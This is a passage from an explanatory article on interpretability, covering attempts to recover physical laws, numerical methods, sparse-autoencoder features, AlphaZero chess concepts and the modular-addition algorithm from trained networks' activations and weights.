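with m₁ and m₂ the masses, r the distance and G a constant. They fine-tuned the orbit network to output the strength of this force, using 9,000 simulated pairs of bodies in full and two moments from each of 1,000 others. The task was to fill in the rest. Since the masses stay the same throughout an orbit, only r changes between a known moment and an unknown one. Then they looked for a formula that would describe the network's predictions.

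The tool for this is symbolic regression. Ordinary regression fits the constants of an equation whose form is chosen in advance, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. The program that Vafa and colleagues used, PySR, maintains a population of candidate formulas, changes and recombines them at random, and refits their constants. It then keeps those that fit well for their length, because longer formulas nearly always fit better. Vafa and colleagues allowed addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and reciprocals, with at most 20 symbols. Newton's law takes about ten symbols, so the search could have found it.

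They ran the search on five random samples of predictions, which they call galaxies, and got five different laws.

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

A control experiment applied the same search to an oracle that is given the true state and predicts a force by averaging the forces in the two most similar cases in its data. The search returned Newton's law in all five samples.

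Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. There is strong evidence that its predictions don't follow Newton's law, since the control shows that the search would have found the law if they did. The five formulas are weaker evidence that it uses a different law for each sample. Three of them do not contain r, so they cannot describe how the force changes along an orbit. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and when no short formula fits, the one it returns depends on chance features of the sample. We would expect a table like this from either a network with five laws or one whose force predictions are simply bad.

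The control oracle contains no law of gravity. It looks up similar cases and averages them, yet symbolic regression still extracted m₁m₂/r² from its outputs. A clean formula therefore shows that the outputs follow a law, but does not show whether the predictor uses that law to compute them.

To make the task easier, Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on systems of just two bodies with comparable masses. The search returned m₁/exp(r), which at least falls with distance but is still wrong. They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's trajectory with 2% of the force values filled in, and most of the models' predictions for the rest were poor. However, they did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and far stronger models have since replaced those three.

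### What spoiled the orbit network

A year later, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, identified a cause in how the bins are represented. The transformer starts with a random vector for each of the 7,000 bins, so neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. To measure how well it had learned this, Liu and colleagues searched the token vectors of the network released by Vafa and colleagues for the direction that best predicts the true coordinate. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86.

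For coordinates spread evenly between −50 and 50, that means a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. An error that large turns a circular orbit into a cloud of points. A network with such a map can hardly compute r, let alone 1/r². Liu and colleagues concede that the network might store a better map in some nonlinear form.

In small experiments on sine waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

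1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, halving the number of bins reduces the error by a factor of 2.5. Using more bins also requires more data, which explains how a network could train on 20 billion tokens and still have a poor map.

The obvious remedy is to feed in the coordinates as plain numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because bins round each prediction to a permitted value, which limits the buildup of errors. When the network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes an input to the next, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues instead used plain numbers and added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers beat bins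 at every size of training set they tried.

The network still did not find Newton's law. That took one more change, to the context length, which is the number of past positions that the network can use. Newton's law is local in time, and two positions are enough to calculate the next. If Δt is the time step and a(t) is the acceleration that gravity causes at position r(t), then approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt².

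Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where the pull at that distance is also 1, with a time step of 0.2. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). In a straight line, it would next reach (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987), close to the true next position of (0.9801, 0.1987). A network that can only use two positions must somehow add this correction, which is the force.

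Liu and colleagues trained transformers with context lengths from 2 to 100 and then applied linear probes, which are simple models that try to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 at a context length of 2, but only about 0.9 at a length of 100. Probes for the shape of the ellipse, described by the lengths of its two axes and a vector pointing to the planet's closest approach to the sun, reached about 0.998 at a length of 100 and roughly 0.9 at a length of 2. The long-context network therefore appears to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

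The long-context networks also predicted better, because fitting a curve through a hundred points averages out the noise, while calculating step by step from the last two points passes every error on. The normal practice of training several networks and keeping the most accurate one would therefore keep the Keplerian network and discard the one that represents the force. Failing to find the force law in the Keplerian network doesn't mean that it has no rule, since it learned Kepler's rule instead of Newton's. "Fit an ellipse and follow it" is short, readable, and correct for any single planet around a heavy sun, but it would break down for three bodies of similar mass.

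It is debatable how far this answers Vafa and colleagues. The new task is easier, because every orbit has the same sun at the centre and no masses vary. The force then depends only on the planet's position, so the network could not learn how it depends on m₁ and m₂. The two groups also measured different things. Liu and colleagues showed that the network represents the force, but Vafa and colleagues had designed their test to avoid relying on such evidence, because it leaves open whether the network uses what it represents. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe can detect only what researchers already know to look for, which means it could not reveal an unknown law.

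### Networks with a place for the force

Other researchers had already recovered the law of gravity from trained networks, using a different architecture. Miles Cranmer and colleagues showed in 2020 how to extract formulas from graph networks, and Pablo Lemos and colleagues applied the approach to the solar system in 2023. A graph network treats every body as a node and every pair of bodies as a link. For each link, a small network f takes the properties of the two bodies and their separation and produces a vector. The vectors that arrive at a body add up to its acceleration:

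aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ f(mᵢ, mⱼ, rᵢ − rⱼ).

Training adjusts f until the accelerations match the recorded orbits. In the solar system version, training also had to find the unknown masses.

Symbolic regression works well on such a network because it only has to describe f, a function of a few variables. Given the surrounding equation, f can hardly represent anything but the force. The search returned m₁m₂/r². As Vafa and colleagues note, Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's laws of motion into the architecture. Dividing by mᵢ imposes the second law, and requiring f to change sign when the two bodies swap places imposes the third. They did not build in the law of gravity, so finding it was a real result, but they did build in the assumptions that forces exist, act between pairs, and add up.

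Liu and colleagues present their three changes (smooth coordinates, noise and a short context) as much weaker assumptions, which is fair, although choosing a context length of 2 required knowledge of Newtonian mechanics. Doing the same for integration would mean designing a network with a reserved place for, say, the leftover integral in integration by parts. The designer would have to decide in advance that the network should integrate by parts, but whether Lample and Charton's network does so is one of the things an extraction is supposed to reveal.

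## Finding the quantities the network computes with

Researchers can look for a transformer's variables in two ways. In the supervised approach, they list quantities that the network might be computing and test the activations for each one. This takes little effort and gives fairly clear answers, but only about the listed quantities. In the unsupervised approach, a second program searches the activations for recurring patterns, and researchers then try to work out what the patterns mean. This can find something nobody thought of, but the results are harder to trust. For integration, the supervised approach is the natural first choice because the textbook method and Risch's algorithm both have named intermediate results. When nobody knows the rule for a task, researchers may have no candidate quantities to test.

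### Probes

The basic supervised tool is the linear probe, which predicts a quantity q from an activation vector h with a weighted sum:

q̂ = w·h + b.

The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations h and the true value of the quantity q for each, and chooses the weights w and constant b of the probe q̂ = w·h + b to minimize the sum of (q − q̂)². If the probe's predictions on new inputs have an R² near 1, the network represents q along the direction w. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the answer is a sum, the researcher converts q̂ into a probability with 1/(1 + exp(−q̂)) and fits w and b to the labels.

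The probe has to be simple. Activations in the early layers contain nearly all the information in the problem, so a powerful enough probe could solve the integral itself, and the researcher would then mistakenly credit the network with the solution.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, dates the heyday of probing to 2016–2019. Researchers in those years tested language networks for syntactic categories, sentence length and much else, and found many kinds of information in the activations. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to think carefully about what its presence proves.

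Even a linear probe can score well just by memorising a label for each token, and control tasks are a way to detect this. The researcher gives every token type a random label, for example 1 for "cos" and "ln" and 0 for "sin" and "exp", and trains the same probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by recognising each token and memorising its label. If it does almost as well on the random labels as on the real quantity, its success on the real quantity may also come from memorisation. The useful measure is the gap between the two scores, called selectivity.

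Probing for the intermediate results of integration by parts would need particular care. For x cos x, the intermediate result v is sin x, but a probe that finds "sin" in the activations may only have detected the "cos" in the problem, because the two occur together in every example. The leftover integral is a better target because it depends on how the solver splits the problem. For x² cos x, the usual split leaves 2x sin x to integrate, which no single token of the problem determines.

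A probe that passes these checks shows that a quantity is decodable, but does not prove that the network uses it. Any quantity closely related to one the network uses will also be decodable, and the oscillator study below contains a clear example.

### A network that predicts a swinging spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, carried out the supervised route from start to finish on a simple physical system. A weight on a spring moves according to

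x″ + 2γx′ + ω₀²x = 0,

where x is the position, ω₀ sets how fast the spring oscillates and γ sets how quickly friction damps the motion. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly studied the case without friction, γ = 0. They generated 5,000 series of 65 time steps and trained small transformers to predict the next position and velocity from the earlier ones. Each series had its own frequency and time step Δt. The transformers received neither number, so they had to infer the motion from the series itself.

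Kantamneni and colleagues first studied an easier task to find out what counts as good evidence. The network gets a series of pairs (x, y) with y = wx, where w is constant within each series, and has to predict y for the next x. The obvious intermediate quantity is w, but a network can predict y without computing it. To get y₂ from x₁, y₁ and x₂, it can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or it can compute x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁.

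Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers and hidden states (activation vectors) of 2 to 32 numbers. The larger ones usually represented w in a form that a linear probe could read, while many of the smallest did not represent it at all. A few seemed to represent w² instead. The researchers detected this with a second, more flexible probe, which searches for any combination a₁w + a₂w² + … that the activations predict well.

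One study proposes four criteria for saying that a network uses a method with an intermediate quantity I. First, a probe should be able to predict I from the hidden states. Second, networks that represent I better should perform better. Third, I should in turn predict nearly all the variation in some hidden state, because a network is unlikely to use a whole hidden state for a quantity it doesn't need. Fourth, replacing the value of I in the hidden state with another should change the output accordingly.

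The last criterion was the hardest to meet. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to make every network behave as if w were 0.5. This worked in 4 of the 25 networks and partly worked in another 5. In the networks that represented w², the outputs corresponded to either 0.5 or −0.5, as expected, since both have the same square.

### Three candidate methods

For the spring, the candidates came from numerical analysis. Its state is the pair s = (x, v), where v is the velocity. The state satisfies s′ = As, where the 2×2 matrix A contains the spring's constants. Three standard methods use A to step from one state to the next.

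The linear multistep method estimates the next state from the rates of change at several recent steps, and its intermediate quantity is AΔt. The Taylor method uses only the latest state but adds higher-order corrections, with intermediate quantities (AΔt)², (AΔt)³ and so on. The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest state by a single matrix, exp(AΔt), which gives the exact answer.

Take a spring with ω₀ = 1, pulled out to x = 1 and released, and a time step of π/2, a quarter of a full swing. The weight should then be passing the centre at full speed, in the state (0, −1). For this spring,

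exp(AΔt) = [cos Δt, sin Δt; −sin Δt, cos Δt] = [0, 1; −1, 0],

where the semicolon separates the two rows, and multiplying (1, 0) by this matrix gives (0, −1). The simplest multistep method, which uses only the latest rate of change, gives (1, −1.57), and a Taylor method with terms up to the third order gives (−0.23, −0.92). The approximate methods work well for small steps, but the training data included steps as long as a full swing.

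The table shows the four criteria for the spring without friction. The first and third rows give the best R² among the 25 networks. The last row gives the share of networks that still predicted better than guessing after Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a hidden state with one reconstructed from the intermediate quantity alone.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
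| Probe finds the quantity | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Quantity accounts for the hidden state | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Network still works after replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential has the best result in every row, and after replacement its prediction errors were about a tenth as large as those of the other two. When Kantamneni and colleagues changed the time step Δt, recalculated the matrix and inserted the corresponding hidden state, the network's predictions changed to match.

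The R² of 0.66 for AΔt, from one of the losing methods, would look like a respectable finding in a study that had tested nothing else. To test how much such a score shows, Kantamneni and colleagues constructed artificial hidden states that contained only exp(AΔt). Probes on these states predicted the intermediate quantities of the two losing methods nearly as well as probes on the real networks did. The matrix exponential is a sum of powers of AΔt, so anything that contains the sum also carries information about its terms. The networks probably never use those terms.

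Calling the result a "matrix exponential" may overstate it, because the name suggests that the network works out A and Δt and then exponentiates. The network could find the matrix with less computation by using two earlier steps, from s₀ to s₁ and from s₁ to s₂. These usually give enough equations to solve for all four entries, much as one pair (x, y) gives w in the easier task. The network would then represent exp(AΔt) without computing an exponential. The evidence supports a rule of the form "find the matrix that takes each state to the next, and apply it once more". This rule is short and readable, and it works for any spring, but the study does not determine how the network finds the matrix.

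### When the answer is not on the list

The same analysis mostly failed for motion with friction. The best R² for predicting the hidden states from a candidate quantity dropped from 0.78 to 0.16, and all three candidates together accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a rough method may be good enough because the motion dies out, and that the matrices are harder to represent because they contain more changing values. They also suggest that the network may use a method other than the three tested.

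Transformers trained only on springs that swing as they slow down seem to have learned some general method, because they also predicted springs with so much friction that they creep back without swinging. The textbook formula for the first case has sines and cosines, while the formula for the second has only exponentials, so a network that had merely fitted the first formula should have failed on the second case.

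Supervised probing can confirm a candidate quantity when the probe scores well, but its basic weakness is that bad scores for every candidate reveal almost nothing about what the network does instead. The force probes on the orbit networks had this limitation, and it would also matter for integration. If probes for leftover integrals and for the coefficients in Risch's algorithm all failed, the remaining hypothesis would be that the network detects traces of differentiation, and nobody has a list of those traces to probe for.

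### Three features in two dimensions

Without a list of the quantities a network computes with, one can inspect the activations one number at a time to see what each responds to, but this mostly fails. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The method occasionally works, and Barez and colleagues mention studies from 2015 and 2016 that found single units tracking quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

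Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record three properties of a formula: whether it contains a logarithm, a root or a tangent. It can give each property a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

logarithm = (1, 0), root = (−0.5, 0.87), tangent = (−0.5, −0.87).

For a formula with a logarithm but neither of the other two properties, the activation is (1, 0). A later layer can take the dot product with each property's direction, which gives 1 for the logarithm and −0.5 for the other two. Setting negative results to zero, as the simple nonlinear function in many MLPs does, leaves 1 for the logarithm and 0 for the others, which is correct. Two numbers can therefore represent all three properties, as long as only one occurs at a time.

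The readings become inaccurate when these features occur together. If a formula contains a logarithm and a root, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0), which is the same result as for a formula with none of them. Superposition therefore works well only for features that are usually absent. Most features of a formula or a sentence are, and 512 dimensions can hold far more than 512 directions that barely overlap.

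Someone reading the activations can't interpret the first of the two numbers by itself, because it is 1 for a logarithm, −0.5 for either a root or a tangent, and other values for mixtures. The activations do represent the features, but along directions that don't line up with the individual numbers.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions without labels. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary and then rebuilds h from them:

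z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

The vector z has one number for every dictionary entry and shows how active that entry is. The function σ makes most of these numbers zero and none of them negative. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where the first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises using many entries at once. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and simply keeps the k largest numbers in z.

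A dictionary entry is one column of W₂, a direction in activation space. In the example with two dimensions, a good dictionary would have three entries, one for each property, and a formula with a logarithm would give z = (1, 0, 0). The entries come without names, so a researcher or a language model names each one by describing what the inputs that activate it most have in common.

By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders could extract features from language models with billions of weights. Much of the research since then has been about how useful these features are.

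### Different runs, different features

If the dictionary entries were the network's own variables, retraining the autoencoder should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. For a dictionary with about 131,000 entries, trained on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They saw the same problem in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

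Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply so far in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with different starting weights on one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a feature whose direction was within about 46 degrees of it. A match that close is unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

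The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Paulo and Belrose found a much lower figure, but they used a larger model and a dictionary eight times the size, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Gerasimov and colleagues then found that unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones and tended to respond to surface details. The automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features but only 11% of the stable ones. To compare how the two groups affected GPT-2's next-word predictions, they deleted features from the autoencoder's output and fed the rest back into the model. Deleting stable features damaged the predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable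 ones.

According to the reply, individual unstable features disappear from one run to the next, but as a group they occupy roughly the same region of activation space in every run. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Every run also found the same plane, but the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to divide a crowded plane into feature directions and each run produced a different one. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this mechanism need not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

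This is only partly reassuring for extracting a rule. Suppose a network stores an angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ), which is roughly what the spring network would need for its matrix. An autoencoder might cover the circle with eight directions, each active for a range of angles, and another run might find the same eight rotated. Both dictionaries would describe the activations well, but neither would contain θ, the rule's only variable. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Bhalla and colleagues that makes the general point that a concept spanning several dimensions can have many equally valid dictionaries.

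Gerasimov and colleagues describe other researchers' attempts to make the dictionaries agree by tying the entries to the data, training on text that the language model generated itself, or learning the features in a fixed order. Their own method collects features from many runs, removes duplicates and builds a new dictionary from those that reappear most often. After some further training, this dictionary rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Training a single autoencoder for longer did not solve the problem, because the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

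Feature stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. With the older loss function shown above, only 0.3% of the features were unstable, but the dictionary captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Allowing more active entries in TopK improved reconstruction but made more features unstable.

### A remainder, and a list

Even the 89% leaves out about a tenth of the variation. In the two-dimensional example, a simple autoencoder whose encoder uses the same three directions would rebuild a formula with both a logarithm and a root at half strength, and the missing half would be part of the variation left out. Losing a tenth may be harmless for someone who wants to know what a text is about, but it is more worrying for a rule of mathematics, which usually depends on exact values. The difference between 71 and 72 determines whether one of the integrals mentioned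 earlier has an elementary answer, but it could easily be too small to show up in a dictionary built to capture most of the variation.

A feature can have a convincing description even when the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the automatic procedure that describes features and scores the descriptions could still give high scores. But almost none of the features were stable across runs. Checking whether features reappear therefore catches a failure that reading the descriptions does not. It is still a fairly weak test, since a pattern can reappear in every run just because it is common in the text.

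Even a perfect dictionary of features would supply only the variables of a rule, and the steps that connect them would have to be found another way. For example, a complete list of an integration network's features might include "the integrand is a product", "one factor is a polynomial" and "the answer is a sum". But it would not show how the network gets from the first two to the third, which someone who wants to integrate needs to know.

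### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

The strongest case of researchers recovering concepts that people apparently lacked comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It combines a search through possible continuations with a convolutional network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Although this network isn't a transformer, its activations are also vectors, so researchers can look for directions in them in the same way.

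McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, listed concepts that human players use and showed with supervised probes that the network represents many of them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that were not on the list.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever the stronger version had learned late in training should make a difference there. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it chooses and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the choice, and that it corresponds to a direction v in the activations. Let zₜ⁺ be the activation after t moves of the chosen line and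 zₜ⁻ the activation after t moves of a rejected one. They looked for the v that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t.

The inequalities require the concept to be more present in the chosen line than in the rejected one at every step. Their direction is reversed if the purpose of the plan is to avoid something. In practice the search also has to exclude v = 0, which satisfies all the inequalities but represents no concept. Keeping the sum small makes most entries of v zero, which is meant to keep anything superfluous out of the concept. Using several rejected lines that branch off at different moves adds more inequalities and makes accidental solutions less likely.

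In a longer preprint of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues first tried a version of the method on concepts that people already had. On positions not used to find the vectors, the inequalities held about 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for the concepts in Stockfish, a conventional chess program. They also tested whether AlphaZero uses the strategic themes by pushing its activations slightly along a theme's vector. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme, and the vectors that had done best on the first test helped most.

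### Filtering for ideas that are teachable and new

The search produces a vector for nearly any position, but most are worthless because they describe well-known ideas or fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, positions where the chosen line satisfies the concept's inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes, with the final version's moves as the answers, and tested it on the rest. They trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games to measure how much such training helps in general. In the examples they show, prototypes taught the concept much better than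 random positions did. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. In the layer they mainly used, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857. A concept counted as new if the main directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

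The novelty test is ingenious but narrower than its name suggests. It compares how the network represents two collections of games, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could pass as new.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four of the best players in the world, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results are anonymous.

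| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The last column is calculated from the puzzle counts. The published table lists +6 for the fourth player, which doesn't match its own numbers. Together, the four players' scores rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

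All four grandmasters improved, which is impressive for players with so little left to learn. But the numbers are small. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain per concept, but a cruder check is less encouraging. There were eight gains and two losses, and ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in nine. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although it made that comparison for the student networks. The players may have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves because those kept turning out to be right. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players this strong, who look for unusual ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

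One of the concepts shows why the puzzles were difficult for the players. In the first puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with its bishop, lets Black drive it away with a pawn, and retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put the bishop directly. The apparently wasted move draws the black pawn forward and weakens the king's position, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. In the second puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares an odd pawn advance in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

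Schut and colleagues describe the concept shared by these two puzzles roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrain the other side's. They say it is unclear exactly what unites the examples for AlphaZero, and that their description may miss much of the concept. They also compared the concept's vector with vectors for known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, though these links don't define the concept.

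The method gave the grandmasters example positions from AlphaZero with solutions, and they had to work out the idea for themselves. The vector was valuable for choosing which examples belong together. But the method produces no written description, so a reader who is not a grandmaster has no statement to apply, and there is no procedure to check step by step. The same approach might work for integration. A researcher would find a direction in the network's activations, collect the problems on which it is most active, and ask a mathematician what those problems have in common. If the mathematician finds a common feature, there is a new rule to write down and test. Otherwise, the only thing left to study is how the network's weights turn its activations into an answer.

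## Reading an algorithm out of the weights by hand: modular addition

Modular addition is the best-known case in which researchers followed a transformer's weights from input to answer. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With modulus 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and a person would add two of them and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. A small transformer learned the task almost perfectly, but its weights contained a very different rule.

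### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on problems of the form "a b =". It has a residual stream of 128 numbers per position, four attention heads, and an MLP with 512 neurons. The network gives each possible answer c from 0 to 112 a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

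The network soon got every training problem right but still failed on the test problems, so it had memorised its examples. Nanda and colleagues kept training it, and after about 10,000 epochs, test accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is the classic form of grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

Grokking needs limited data and some pressure towards simplicity, here weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The network never generalised without weight decay or a substitute for it. It generalised at once when the training set contained 60% or more of the problems, and did not generalise within 40,000 epochs when it contained 10% or 20%. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising takes more weight with every extra example, while a general rule needs the same amount however many examples there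 are. Given enough examples, weight decay therefore favours the rule.

### Numbers as angles

The first clue to the rule was in the embedding, the table that gives each number from 0 to 112 its starting vector. Each of the vector's 128 entries takes 113 values, one for each number. A Fourier transform rewrites such a list of values as a sum of waves. There are 56 possible frequencies, and a wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the list. Only six frequencies had noticeable strength in this embedding, whereas a random table would contain all 56 at similar strength. The later parts of the network used five of the six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

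For a frequency k, write w = 2πk/113. The pair (cos wa, sin wa) is a point on a circle at the angle wa, and the network places each number a on five such circles, one per frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and sums wrap around at 113 because a full turn returns to the same point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that waves suit this task because adding a constant to a number shifts each wave by a fixed angle, so a few circles can represent the whole addition table. It adds that a network need not carry out the resulting formula literally.

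The network has coordinates, not angles, so it has to add angles with the school identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

It then compares the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc.

This is largest when c is the correct answer. Finally, the network adds up these scores over its frequencies.

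### An example with modulus 7

Take a = 5 and b = 4 with modulus 7. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 lies at 257 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 lies at 206 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 and (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97.

The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 103 degrees, which is exactly where the number 2 sits.

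The score of an answer c is the sum of cos(2πk(9 − c)/7) over the frequencies k. With modulus 7 there are three frequencies.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

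Frequency 1 alone gives the correct answer the highest score, but the scores for answers 1 and 3 are fairly close. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the algorithm as imprecise on a single circle for this reason. With all three frequencies, the correct answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5.

The problem is much worse with modulus 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, so a tiny inaccuracy could put it ahead of the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, it would score about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the correct answer. A network can therefore use just a few of the 56 frequencies, provided that the same wrong answers do not score close to the correct one at all of them.

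The network's specific frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, are largely accidental and not part of the rule. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed from network to network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this for a simpler network without attention, where the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with.

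### Where the multiplication happens

Layers can easily add numbers, but the identities call for products such as cos wa cos wb. Attention can supply them. At the "=" position, each head divides its attention between a and b, and Nanda and colleagues found that the share going to a is close to

A = 0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb),

where α is between 0.26 and 0.29 in size and β is smaller. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from the two positions. Suppose it copies cos wa and cos wb, and ignore the β term. A little algebra then gives

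A cos wa + (1 − A) cos wb = ½(cos wa + cos wb) + α(cos wa − cos wb)².

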